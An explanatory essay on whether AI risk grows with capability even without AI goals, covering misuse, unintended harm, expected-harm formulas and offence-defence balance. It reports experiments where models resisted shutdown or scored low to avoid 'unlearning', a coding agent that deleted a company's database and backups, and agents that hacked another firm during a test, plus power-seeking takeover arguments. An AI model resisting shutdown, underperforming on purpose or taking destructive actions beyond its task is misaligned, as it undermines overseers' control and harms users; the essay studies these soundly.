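# Does the risk from general AI automation rise with each new capability, even when AI has no goals of its own?

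## What do "capability", "risk" and "goals of its own" mean here?

General AI automation is the use of one AI system to do many different kinds of work for people, such as writing software, answering customers and checking invoices. People disagree about whether such a system becomes more dangerous with each new thing it learns to do. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI might develop goals of its own. A simpler worry is that a tool that can do more can also do more damage, even if it has no goals. The terms in this debate are ambiguous, and an ordinary office errand shows where.

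### One errand, three kinds of goal

Suppose the finance director of a mid-sized company asks an AI agent to cut the company's cloud bill, the monthly charge for the computers and storage it rents over the internet. The task is realistic. In June, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, previewed an agent that answers questions about costs, identifies idle machines and investigates sudden jumps in spending. That agent does not yet change the infrastructure itself, according to the trade publication TechTarget. General coding agents can make such changes if they have the right passwords, so suppose the director uses one.

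"Cut the bill" is a *given goal*, an aim that a person sets for the AI. To reach it, the agent adopts *sub-goals*, such as finding the idle machines, getting permission to switch them off and deleting old copies of data. The director asked for none of these, but each helps to cut the bill. An *own goal* would be an aim that no person set but that the agent pursued across situations. If the agent hoarded spare computing power while cutting the bill, and again while drafting a contract or planning the staff party, where the extra power didn't help, an own goal would start to look like a better explanation than a sub-goal.

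Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define a goal as a desired state of the world, or a set of such states, and add that people's goals are often vague or unspoken. Any future in which next month's invoice is smaller would satisfy the director's instruction to "cut the bill", even one in which the customer database no longer exists. The director wants only some of those futures and has not said which, so an AI with no goals of its own can still do a good deal of harm by bringing about one the director doesn't want.

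### Why behaviour rarely settles the matter

Suppose the agent blocks an attempt to switch it off halfway through the errand. Staying on is a sub-goal if the agent did this because it couldn't otherwise finish the errand, and a goal of its own if training left it with a tendency to keep running whatever the task. The log of commands would be the same in both cases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives a similar example of an AI that manages a supply chain. It might line up backup suppliers, hold on to its own computing resources and resist shutdown at busy times because these are effective ways to do its job, without "wanting" power in any human sense.

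Palisade Research reported that some AI models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism that would have interrupted a set of maths problems. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had to request the problems one at a time, and at the third request it saw a notice that the next one would shut it down. The team counted Gemini as compliant only if it made the next request immediately, which it did in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the prompt included an instruction to allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. It reached 100% when the prompt made clear that shutdown took precedence over every other instruction, and stayed there when the team added that a newer model would replace Gemini and that Gemini itself would be wiped. If the model had a strong drive to survive, it should have appeared in that last version.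 The team attributed the non-compliance to a conflict between the goal Gemini was given and an unclear instruction, but did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

In the discussion under the write-up, one commenter objected that a model which works out that shutdown would hurt its task is already doing the reasoning that people fear, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs it. One of the investigators replied that the results can be explained by the model reasoning that this shutdown would spoil this task, without a general habit of self-preservation instilled by training. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides accept that working on the maths problems led the model to resist the shutdown. This report calls that resistance a sub-goal, and any damage done in pursuing it still counts.

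Gerson and Aditya, in *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, had the same problem with the model DeepSeek R1. They told R1 that if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test, it would miss deployment and undergo "unlearning". R1, which can score close to 100%, scored 50% or lower in about 60% of runs. Its written reasoning suggested that it had read the instructions as a request to do badly, so the low scores weren't clear evidence of self-protection. Two rewordings that removed the confusion reduced the rate of low scores to 6.5% and 4.2%.

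Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing on philosophical grounds that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed a system is. In their example, a mouse's path through a maze fits several possible goals, such as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or ending its hunger. The general problem is telling a goal with one set of conditions from a goal with the same conditions plus one more. For the agent in the office, "cut the bill" and "cut the bill and stay switched on" predict the same commands in every run where nobody tries to switch it off.

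This warning seems right for records of ordinary work but looks too strong for experiments, because the Google DeepMind team did learn something by changing the instructions and watching what happened. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the experimenter can observe everything, and the agent pursues the goal optimally and carries it over perfectly to new settings. No real agent meets these conditions. With animals, an observer can at least start from a short list of likely drives, such as feeding and fleeing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers still dispute which drives, if any, exist in language models, the kind of AI inside today's agents. The sensible default is to describe what a system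 did, and to keep the term "own goal" for behaviour that persists after both the task and the instructions have changed.

### Capability and agents

A *capability* is a kind of task that an AI system can complete at a given standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, in specific conditions. For example, an agent that identifies idle machines correctly nine times in ten is useful for drawing up a list of them, while one that is right 999 times in 1,000 might be reliable enough to switch them off. Whether that is a new capability or an improvement on an old one depends partly on how we choose to count capabilities, which makes any claim about "each new capability" harder to test than it sounds.

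Capability is also separate from access. An agent may be perfectly able to delete a database and lack the password.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions to complete a task. In a coding agent, the language model generates a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Being an agent doesn't imply having an inner life. Grey and Segerie define agency by observable behaviour, so a chess program that moves steadily towards checkmate however the opponent plays shows agency, whether or not it wants to win.

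In late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, sometimes working in large teams. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents running commands, rewriting code and operating companies' live systems. Users can let them proceed without approving each step. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, reported that agents could reliably complete only some programming tasks of about half an hour.

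### Risk: the expected and the worst

In everyday speech, "risk" can mean a danger, a chance, or the worst thing anyone can think of. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. *Expected harm* is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all possible harms. The *worst possible harm* is the most severe one, however unlikely it is.

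The worst possible harm and the expected harm can move in opposite directions. Suppose two agents could do the finance director's errand, with invented figures for each. The clumsy one can only write recommendations, and one time in ten a bad recommendation costs the company €5,000. The better one changes the systems itself and rarely makes mistakes, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying data worth €1 million. Switching to the better agent makes the worst possible harm 200 times as large, but cuts expected harm per errand from €500 to €100. If the chance of destroying the data is really 1 in 1,000, however, the better agent's expected harm is €1,000, and the director would have done better with the clumsy one.

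There are still reasons to watch the worst case separately. Grey and Segerie stress that people cannot learn from a catastrophe that permanently ends or cripples civilisation, so they cannot rely on the usual method of fixing things after the first accident. The probabilities may also be too uncertain to use in calculating expected harm. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on whether AI systems will permanently escape human control ranges from "implausible" to a serious possibility of human extinction. An estimate of expected harm based on these opinions would depend mostly on which experts were asked.

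### Three routes to harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. This report uses the same categories, with one adjustment to malfunctions.

*Misuse* means a person deliberately using AI to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues' discussion of misuse covers scams and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. In the office, a thief with the director's password could ask the same agent to find where customer records are stored and copy them out. The agent's ability to find its way around the company's systems, which made it good at cutting the bill, would also help the thief.

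*Unintended harm* is harm that an AI causes during a task without anyone involved intending it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April a coding agent on a routine task deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company whose software runs rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours. According to Ji and colleagues, the agent was reportedly working in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, and its instruction had not restricted it to that copy.

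That counts as a malfunction under Bengio and colleagues' definition, which is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. But the commands worked, and the problem was an incomplete instruction. "Unintended harm" covers such cases without settling whose fault they were. They are also easy to produce. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents harmless infrastructure tasks, most of them with some detail deliberately left out, and switched off the requests for approval. Depending on the agent and model, the agents acted on the wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Because the test left out details on purpose, these figures don't show how often such accidents happen in daily work.

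*Systemic harm* comes from many uses of AI together, with no single misuse or malfunction behind it. If thousands of companies hand their cloud bills to agents, each may save money, and the junior staff who used to learn the systems by doing that job may never get hired. Bengio and colleagues place effects on jobs and on human autonomy here. The early evidence that they cite is mixed: no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. (European law uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.)

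These routes overlap. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit into a single category.

Researchers classify *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want, in different ways. Grey and Segerie make it one of their three main categories, alongside misuse and systemic risks, and treat accidents as making all three worse. Bengio and colleagues put it under malfunctions, as a possible cause of *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. They describe two ways misalignment can arise, and only the second looks like a goal of the system's own. In *goal misspecification*, people give the system a goal that poorly captures what they meant, as "cut the bill" might. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the system draws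 the wrong lesson from training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, still pursuing an aim that nobody had set.

So an AI without goals of its own can still be misaligned. It can also contribute to loss of control, since a person could misuse it by instructing it to undermine oversight. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when PocketOS's customers lost some control for 30 hours.

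### Three claims

Someone who says that AI grows riskier as it grows more capable may mean any of the following.

1. *The worst possible harm grows with capability.* One credible path to a larger disaster than before would support this, however unlikely the disaster.
2. *Expected harm grows with capability.* This needs probabilities as well as bad outcomes. They depend on how often people misuse AI, how often agents err, and how well safeguards work, meaning a developer's measures against harmful use, such as refusals, filters and limits on access.
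3. *Each new capability adds to expected harm.* What counts is marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to what existing tools already make possible. Expected harm could rise over the years and this claim could still be false, because a single capability that left expected harm unchanged, or lowered it, would refute it. An agent that learned to stop and ask the director which database to delete would be a candidate.

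## Why would risk rise with capability if the AI wants nothing?

The danger of a nuclear bomb depends on how much it can destroy and who might set it off, not on whether it wants to kill anyone. Some people think of AI in the same way. Many of them expect AI to end up with goals of its own, but that is hard to prove, and they think a simpler argument for caution is enough.

### The argument step by step

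The simpler case goes roughly like this.

1. Some people want to do harm on a large scale, and far more people will accept a small risk to others for the sake of something they want.
2. Much of what holds these people back is a lack of ability. They don't have the skill, the time, the money or enough willing helpers.
3. An AI that carries out tasks supplies ability to whoever gives it a task, unless something stops it.
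4. The more kinds of task the AI can complete, and the better it completes them, the more ability it supplies.
5. So as AI becomes more capable, people can do more harm on purpose, by mistake and in aggregate.

None of the premises involves the AI having its own goals. But the conclusion is about what people *could* do, so it is closer to a claim about the worst possible harm than about expected harm. The exception "unless something stops it" is also broad enough to cover many safeguards.

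Premise 1 is easy to accept for deliberate harm. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 14 people. As an example of carelessness, suppose a button grants your dearest wish but has a 0.01% chance of killing everybody. Perhaps few people would press it knowing this, but more might if a long supply chain or layers of management hid the risk from them. One press is almost certainly harmless, but if 10,000 people press it once each and the risks are independent, the chance that everybody dies is 63%. Real risks rarely have such exact odds, and hardly any threaten all of humanity, but many small risks can add up in this way without anyone meaning harm.

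AI Impacts' wiki page *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* makes a related argument about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Some technologies other than AI, such as engineered plagues, would endanger humanity if anyone developed them. AI will speed up their development and bring them within reach of more people, so AI endangers humanity too. The argument has four versions: AI might make people face dangerous technologies sooner, give small groups the means to destroy without giving everyone else the means to defend themselves, make powerful technologies so common that a catastrophic accident becomes more likely, or let large projects go ahead with hardly any staff.

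The argument about staff matters most for general AI automation. Until now, a genocide or a secret weapons programme has needed many people, any of whom could refuse, botch the job or call the police. An AI that can only do chemistry replaces the chemist, but one that can also keep the accounts, order the supplies and write the letters replaces most of the people who might have reported the project, even though none of those extra skills looks dangerous.

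AI Impacts also lists objections. The argument about staff leaves the strength of the effect unspecified, and if AI adds to the world's supply of thinking, it should also speed up work on protection. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds that people might develop a catastrophic technology and never use it, and that anything deadly enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI. These are fair points, but nearly all of them concern the size of the effect, and they don't show that it is zero.

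The effect could be large. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Amodei assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems do whatever people ask. Even such obedient systems would give the expert's ability to a "disturbed loner" who has the motive but lacks the skill or discipline, so the danger would rise without anyone becoming more malicious.

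Amodei thinks the strongest objection is that bad actors may not use the help. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and might take months of patience that most disturbed individuals don't have. Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change, organised terrorists do have patience, and an attack needs to happen only once. These are good reasons to reject the claim that there will never be an attack, but they are less help in estimating how often attacks will happen. Amodei himself would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible. He also attaches a condition to his general principle, which is that AI keeps lowering the barrier to destruction "without countermeasures".

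### When the goals belong to a person

A better-known argument about AI catastrophe does depend on the AI's goals. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research (*advanced capability*). They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives (*agentic planning*). They understand how gaining or keeping power over people would affect those plans (*strategic awareness*).

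Carlsmith's argument has six steps. First, people will be able to build such systems by 2070. Second, they will have strong incentives to do so. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to use. Fourth, some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage. Fifth, this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six hold at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and called this "a very specific type of worry", one of many that people might have about AI.

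A modified version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment shows what changes if the AI has no objectives of its own. In the original, an AI tasked with making paperclips turns all the matter it can get, including people, into paperclips. In the modified version, the AI is superb at production but has no grasp of strategy, so a person who wants power supplies the strategy. This person breaks the scheme into steps, guides the AI when judgement is needed, hides what is going on and decides when to expand. Everyone else ends up as powerless as in the original.

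The modified story keeps the advanced capability and the idea that power helps with almost any goal, whether a person's or a machine's. It drops the idea that the AI's objectives have gone wrong. An AI that obeyed its user perfectly would be most useful to the schemer, so fixing misalignment between AIs and their users wouldn't remove this danger.

The AI in the story also does no planning, but that assumption is unnecessary and already slightly out of date. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner even if it has objectives only once somebody gives it a task, and today's coding agents plan in that sense. If a person gives such an agent a harmful goal and no safeguard stops it, the agent will work out many of the sub-goals without help.

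A scenario without power-seeking AI is less frightening in one respect. Carlsmith points out that radioactive contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to escape the clean-up. Similarly, AI systems that don't seek power may do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they won't resist when people step in. In a case of misuse, the person responsible will resist, but that person can be imprisoned. If people were the only danger, governments could let only vetted people use the most capable systems, but that wouldn't stop an AI from acting on its own.

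Harm that spreads without anyone's help is an exception. In a footnote, Carlsmith says that pathogens and computer viruses resemble a power-seeking AI more closely than contamination does, because they are optimised to copy themselves. A person who released a pathogen or virus wouldn't have to keep directing it, and arresting that person wouldn't stop it from spreading.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, was a sophisticated weapon with no goals. It only partly supports the argument, because the people behind it, who by most accounts worked for governments, spent years planning and gathering intelligence. An ordinary criminal could not do the same unless that work became much easier too.

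### Three objections

This may just be the old problem of *dual-use technology*, which has both good and harmful uses. Nuclear technology, for example, also does terrible damage in the wrong hands. AI Impacts reports a similar objection, that the argument that people with much more power might choose futures others would find catastrophic applies to anything that empowers people, not just AI. People who think AI is different reply that it has a broader range of uses, is easier to copy and is still improving. One AI might help with hacking, persuasion and research, while a nuclear weapon can only destroy, and copying the AI costs almost nothing.

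AI does differ from other dual-use technologies in its breadth and in how easily it can be copied. Its improvement is a weaker distinction, since most technologies improve. But the objection wouldn't settle much even if AI were an ordinary dual-use technology, because it could still be dangerous. The objection matters more when people ask whether a capability is worth having. Electricity and good schools also make people more able to do harm, but people don't consider schools a threat because the good uses far outweigh the bad. The same may be true of many of AI's capabilities.

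Another objection is that the argument hasn't dropped anything from Carlsmith's, because if a person supplies the planning and strategic awareness, the person and the AI together have all three properties. Carlsmith could accept this. In one of his report's examples, a company automates its chief executive's long-term planning by linking several systems, including one that generates plans, one that predicts earnings and one that checks whether judges would find a plan legal and ethical. None of the systems pursues profit on its own, but the combination does, and humans could do the work of some of these systems.

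Those who want to separate misuse by people from the danger of a power-seeking AI reply that it matters whether a person or the AI does the planning. They argue that police, treaties and access controls work on people, while an AI with bad objectives is a technical problem. They add that a person who directs an AI leaves traces and can direct only so many systems at once. The point about remedies is right, and it is enough to justify treating misuse separately. The other two points are instead reasons to worry less about an AI without goals of its own than about one that seeks power, and they will matter less as agents need less direction.

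The last objection is that misuse might be disastrous and still leave humanity able to recover. The usual reply is that if the schemer with the paperclip AI takes over for good, everyone else loses their say in the future, and may lose their lives if the schemer has no use for them. This is true, but it assumes that the scheme works. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and that evidence for one step in a sequence is not evidence for the whole sequence. The paperclip story doesn't explain why all three would fail, so the objection holds for extinction.

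It weakens the claim about expected harm much less, since harm can be very bad without being existential or requiring anyone to take over the world. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that laws in California and New York define a risk as catastrophic if it materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

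### Expected harm as a formula

Whether expected harm rises depends on several quantities that can move in different directions. For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, which leaves the marginal risk. Their calculation covers misuse only. A version that shows safeguards separately and makes room for the other routes to harm looks like this:

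expected harm = (N × p × u × S) + (T × e × D) + Y

The first bracket covers misuse. N is the number of ill-intentioned users in a year, each making one attempt, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the AI's help. u is the share of attempts that safeguards fail to block, and S is the average severity of a success. The second bracket covers unintended harm. T is the number of tasks that people give to AI, e is the chance that a task does damage nobody wanted, and D is the average damage. Y is systemic harm, which is harder to split into factors because it has no separate attacks or accidents to count.

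Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users want to misuse an AI. An old AI has no safeguards and gives each of them a 0.1% chance of success. A new AI would raise that chance to 1%, but its developer adds safeguards that block 95% of attempts.

| Situation | Users (N) | Chance of success (p) | Share not blocked (u) | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI, no safeguards | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 1 |
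| New AI, safeguards working | 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 0.5 |
| New AI, safeguards gone | 1,000 | 1% | 100% | 10 |

The new AI is ten times as useful to an attacker, yet the expected number of successes halves. Without the safeguards, the expected number rises to 10. The safeguards could disappear if a company removed them to save money, or if the AI were an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Anterola and colleagues account for this with a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. Ordinary public access through the company's service counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and open weights can count as more, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards.

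To keep the expected number of successes at 1, the developer would have to block 90% of attempts. In general, if a new model makes unblocked attempts ten times as likely to succeed, the share of attempts that gets through has to fall to a tenth of its previous level to keep the expected number of successes the same.

The fall to 0.5 also depends on the optimistic assumption that blocked users give up. If the 950 blocked users instead go back to the old AI, which still gives each of them a 0.1% chance, they add 0.95 expected successes to the 0.5 from users who got through. The total is then 1.45, which is higher than before the new AI arrived. As long as people can return to the old tool, safeguards on the new one can limit how much risk it adds but can't reduce the total below its original level. Reducing it further requires taking the old tool away, catching the people who use it or improving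 their targets' defences.

N and S can rise too. An easier attack may tempt more people to try, and a successful attacker with a better AI may do more damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change the factors in one of the models, and the team also had language models play experts to produce estimates at scale. Estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time in seven of the nine models, and all four factors contributed, with none dominating. The team advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

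That caution seems right, since even the harm to subtract is uncertain. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. An AI could add tens of billions of dollars of harm and the total would still be well within that range.

Unintended harm can also grow as an AI's error rate falls, if people give it more work. Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year and 1% go wrong, causing 10 accidents. A better agent makes half as many mistakes per task, so the company trusts it with 5,000 tasks, and now there are 25 accidents. The company may well be better off overall, because the agent handles 4,000 more tasks.

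Sienicki and Sienicki argue for similar reasons that more capable AI does not simply mean greater danger. They use separate sets of factors for misuse, autonomous failure, organisational failure and competition between developers. How autonomously the AI acts is a factor in autonomous failure but not in their reduced formula for misuse, because a system can make a person more able to do harm while doing little by itself.

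### What one new capability adds

Many attacks succeed only if every one of several steps works. Anterola and colleagues therefore calculate the chance of success in the formula by multiplying the chances that each step works, given that the earlier ones did.

Suppose an attack takes two skills and a would-be attacker has neither. If an AI learns only the first, the attacker's chance of success stays at zero. If it then learns the second, the chance may jump to 80%. Whichever skill the AI learns last appears to add all the danger, so how much risk each capability adds may depend on which capabilities came before it.

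When a harmful task requires several skills, someone who examines each new AI capability separately could truthfully report many times in a row that it added no risk, until one supplies the last missing skill. But many capabilities never lead to that point, because the missing step is one that AI doesn't help with, such as getting a rare material.

The pattern reverses when a step can be done in more than one way, because the better one method works, the less an improvement in another adds. For example, an intruder can enter a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If each method independently has a 50% chance of working, an intruder who tries both has a 75% chance of getting in. If the trick always worked, an AI that became better at exploiting flaws would not raise the chance of getting in.

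### Possible harm and expected harm

The claim that the worst possible harm grows with capability is the easiest of the three to defend, at least in a weak form. If an AI gains an ability and loses none, people can still do everything with it that they could do before. The list of possible harms gets longer or stays the same, so the worst possible harm can't become milder.

A new capability doesn't always make the worst case worse. Learning to translate Latin, for example, probably doesn't change it. And if nuclear war could already cause extinction, the worst case can't get any worse, though new capabilities may make it more likely by enabling more people to cause it.

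Expected harm need not rise with each new ability, because a new ability can also make existing harms less likely. For example, an AI that learns to find security flaws helps both the attackers who exploit them and the defenders who fix them. The effect on expected harm then depends on the *offence-defence balance*, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms become less likely and less severe when this balance shifts towards defence, and more likely or more damaging when it shifts towards offence.

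As the same ability improves, it can even favour attackers at first and defenders later. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe studied simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on software flaws. In both, increased investment by the two sides favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high. An article in War on the Rocks explains why this happens with software. When both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first by finding ones the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds all the flaws, leaving none for the attacker to exploit.

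In a toy model of this pattern, a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender are equally likely to find any given flaw, independently of each other. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't fixed it.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
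| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the danger peaks when each side finds half the flaws, then falls to zero when each side finds them all. Improving from 10% to 50% therefore makes the program less safe, while improving from 50% to 90% makes it safer. If defenders fix only half of what they find, the danger never falls. The ability to find flaws is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much repair work people do.

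Other fields may be harder to defend. In biology, according to Amodei, an infectious agent spreads without help while detection, vaccines and treatment take a great deal of organising, so most of the damage may come before the response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Amodei is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where enough investment might let defence keep up. The same advance in scientific reasoning could therefore lower expected harm in one field and raise it in another.

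### Adding or multiplying

The misuse part of the formula is a product, so it is zero if any factor is zero. If nobody has bad intentions, for example, expected harm from misuse is zero, however capable the AI is. This is correct for misuse, but it can be a poor guide for deciding which users to investigate.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) score 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Their AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) runs from 0 to 100 and adds three components: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for, and the actual or potential impact. A traditional risk equation instead multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact.

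Guru and colleagues explain the choice with the case of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working attack tool, such as one that can spread from computer to computer. Because this user intends no harm, multiplying would give zero, and nobody would investigate further. Yet the model has made a dangerous tool for someone who couldn't have made it alone. In their second case, a user with plainly malicious aims builds working malware, but nobody has found a victim. Multiplying would give zero here too, just when an early warning would be most useful.

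Because the ARiES score is a sum, it doesn't track the chance of a successful attack, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. In an invented example with marks out of ten, a user who scores 9 for threat, 0 for the model's contribution and 9 for impact has a total of 18, as does a user who scores 6 on all three. Multiplying the marks would give 0 for the first user and 216 for the second. The AI made no difference to the first user, so the marginal risk is nil, but it may have made the second user's attack possible. A rising average ARiES score would therefore be a sign of more worrying behaviour, but showing that expected harm had also risen would take other evidence.

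The formula for expected harm includes the inexperienced user's accidents under unintended harm, such as the damage if the tool gets out of control and spreads to other people's computers. If someone with worse intentions finds and uses the tool, the harm counts as misuse, and safeguards on the AI can no longer block it because the tool works without the AI.

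## Is specific misuse the only thing that matters?

Many people accept that someone could do harm with AI but don't think its growing abilities are the problem. They usually give one of three reasons. Some say that AI is a tool, so harm comes only from people who intend it. Others say that capability in general isn't dangerous, and that people should identify specific dangers and defend against each. Others say that only marginal risk counts, because much of what AI offers is already available. Someone can accept any one of these reasons and reject the others. The second is by far the strongest.

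### The tool argument

An AI with no goals of its own seems similar to a kitchen knife, since it does nothing until somebody gives it a task. After a stabbing, the police pursue the attacker and not the shop that sold the knife. If harm always starts with a person who wants to cause it, it makes sense to stop those people and let everyone else have good tools.

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, technology journalist Franzen (2026) worries much less about AI exterminating people than about people using AI to hurt and kill each other. Franzen believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if it attacked anyway, people could fight back, partly with other AIs of similar power.

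Neither belief supports the idea that AI is just a tool. Tools don't value anything, and an AI that spared humanity because it valued humanity would have a goal of its own. Intelligence probably doesn't bring good values, since very clever people have planned wars and massacres. Both beliefs are also about deliberate extermination, so they don't rule out harms such as an agent deleting a company's customer database. Franzen ranks the dangers, though, and doesn't claim that misuse is the only one.

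More importantly, the tool argument hardly conflicts with the claim it is meant to rebut. Even if only people with bad intentions ever did harm, they would do more of it with a machine gun than with a penknife. In the formula for expected harm, this assumption removes accidents and systemic harm but leaves the part for misuse unchanged.

A better version blames people for carelessness as well as malice. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) discuss the official investigations that began after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. They object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They warn that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, and neglect the environment the company designed and its managers' decisions, may end up giving the company a defence.

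This seems right about responsibility, but it is inconsistent with the claim that harm comes only from people who intend it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) stresses that nobody had specifically authorised what the AI models did in that incident and others like it. Identifying who is at fault also doesn't determine how much harm to expect. A careless driver is at fault whether on a moped or in a lorry, but is likely to kill more people in the lorry.

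### The argument for specific dangers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a tool that people can and should control. Unlike proponents of the tool argument, they don't think that only misuse does harm. They also discuss accidents, arms races, misalignment and systemic risks, and they consider systemic risks such as rising inequality and mass surveillance far more important than catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. In a later essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) single out cyberattacks as an urgent danger and call for defences against biological and military dangers too.

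They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean harmless or dull. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written a few months after the first essay, restates the main idea that a long chain of causes lies between a new capability and any effect on society. Somebody has to turn the capability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. People can step in at each stage, which in their view makes the speed of capability improvements less worrying.

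The most important part of this chain is the link between capability and *power*, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. They describe the usual fear that AI systems will gain more and more power as their capabilities grow, and that people will then lose control of them. Those who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human, are pessimistic about keeping power away from such systems, so they work on making powerful systems act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they would rather stop capable systems from getting dangerous amounts of power.

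The finance director could limit the power of the agent that cuts the cloud bill by giving it a password that only lets it read the accounts. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, which means giving each user only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a set limit, and designs that let people reverse what a system has done. All of these measures reduce expected harm without making the AI less capable.

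This distinction shows that capability doesn't automatically lead to harm. But an agent that can only read the accounts can't switch off the idle machines either, so the director has a reason to give it more access, and that reason gets stronger each time the agent improves. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this temptation, but they expect market forces to hold it in check, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. Market forces probably do discourage frequent mistakes that hurt the company making them, but they are less effective against mistakes that happen once in 10,000 tasks or that hurt someone else.

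### Resilience or restricted access?

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misuse. An attacker who wants to steal passwords from a large company's staff may use AI to read public profiles, choose a target and write a friendly email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user works in marketing or fraud, so a model will either refuse many honest people or help some criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and training for staff. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for dangerous materials.

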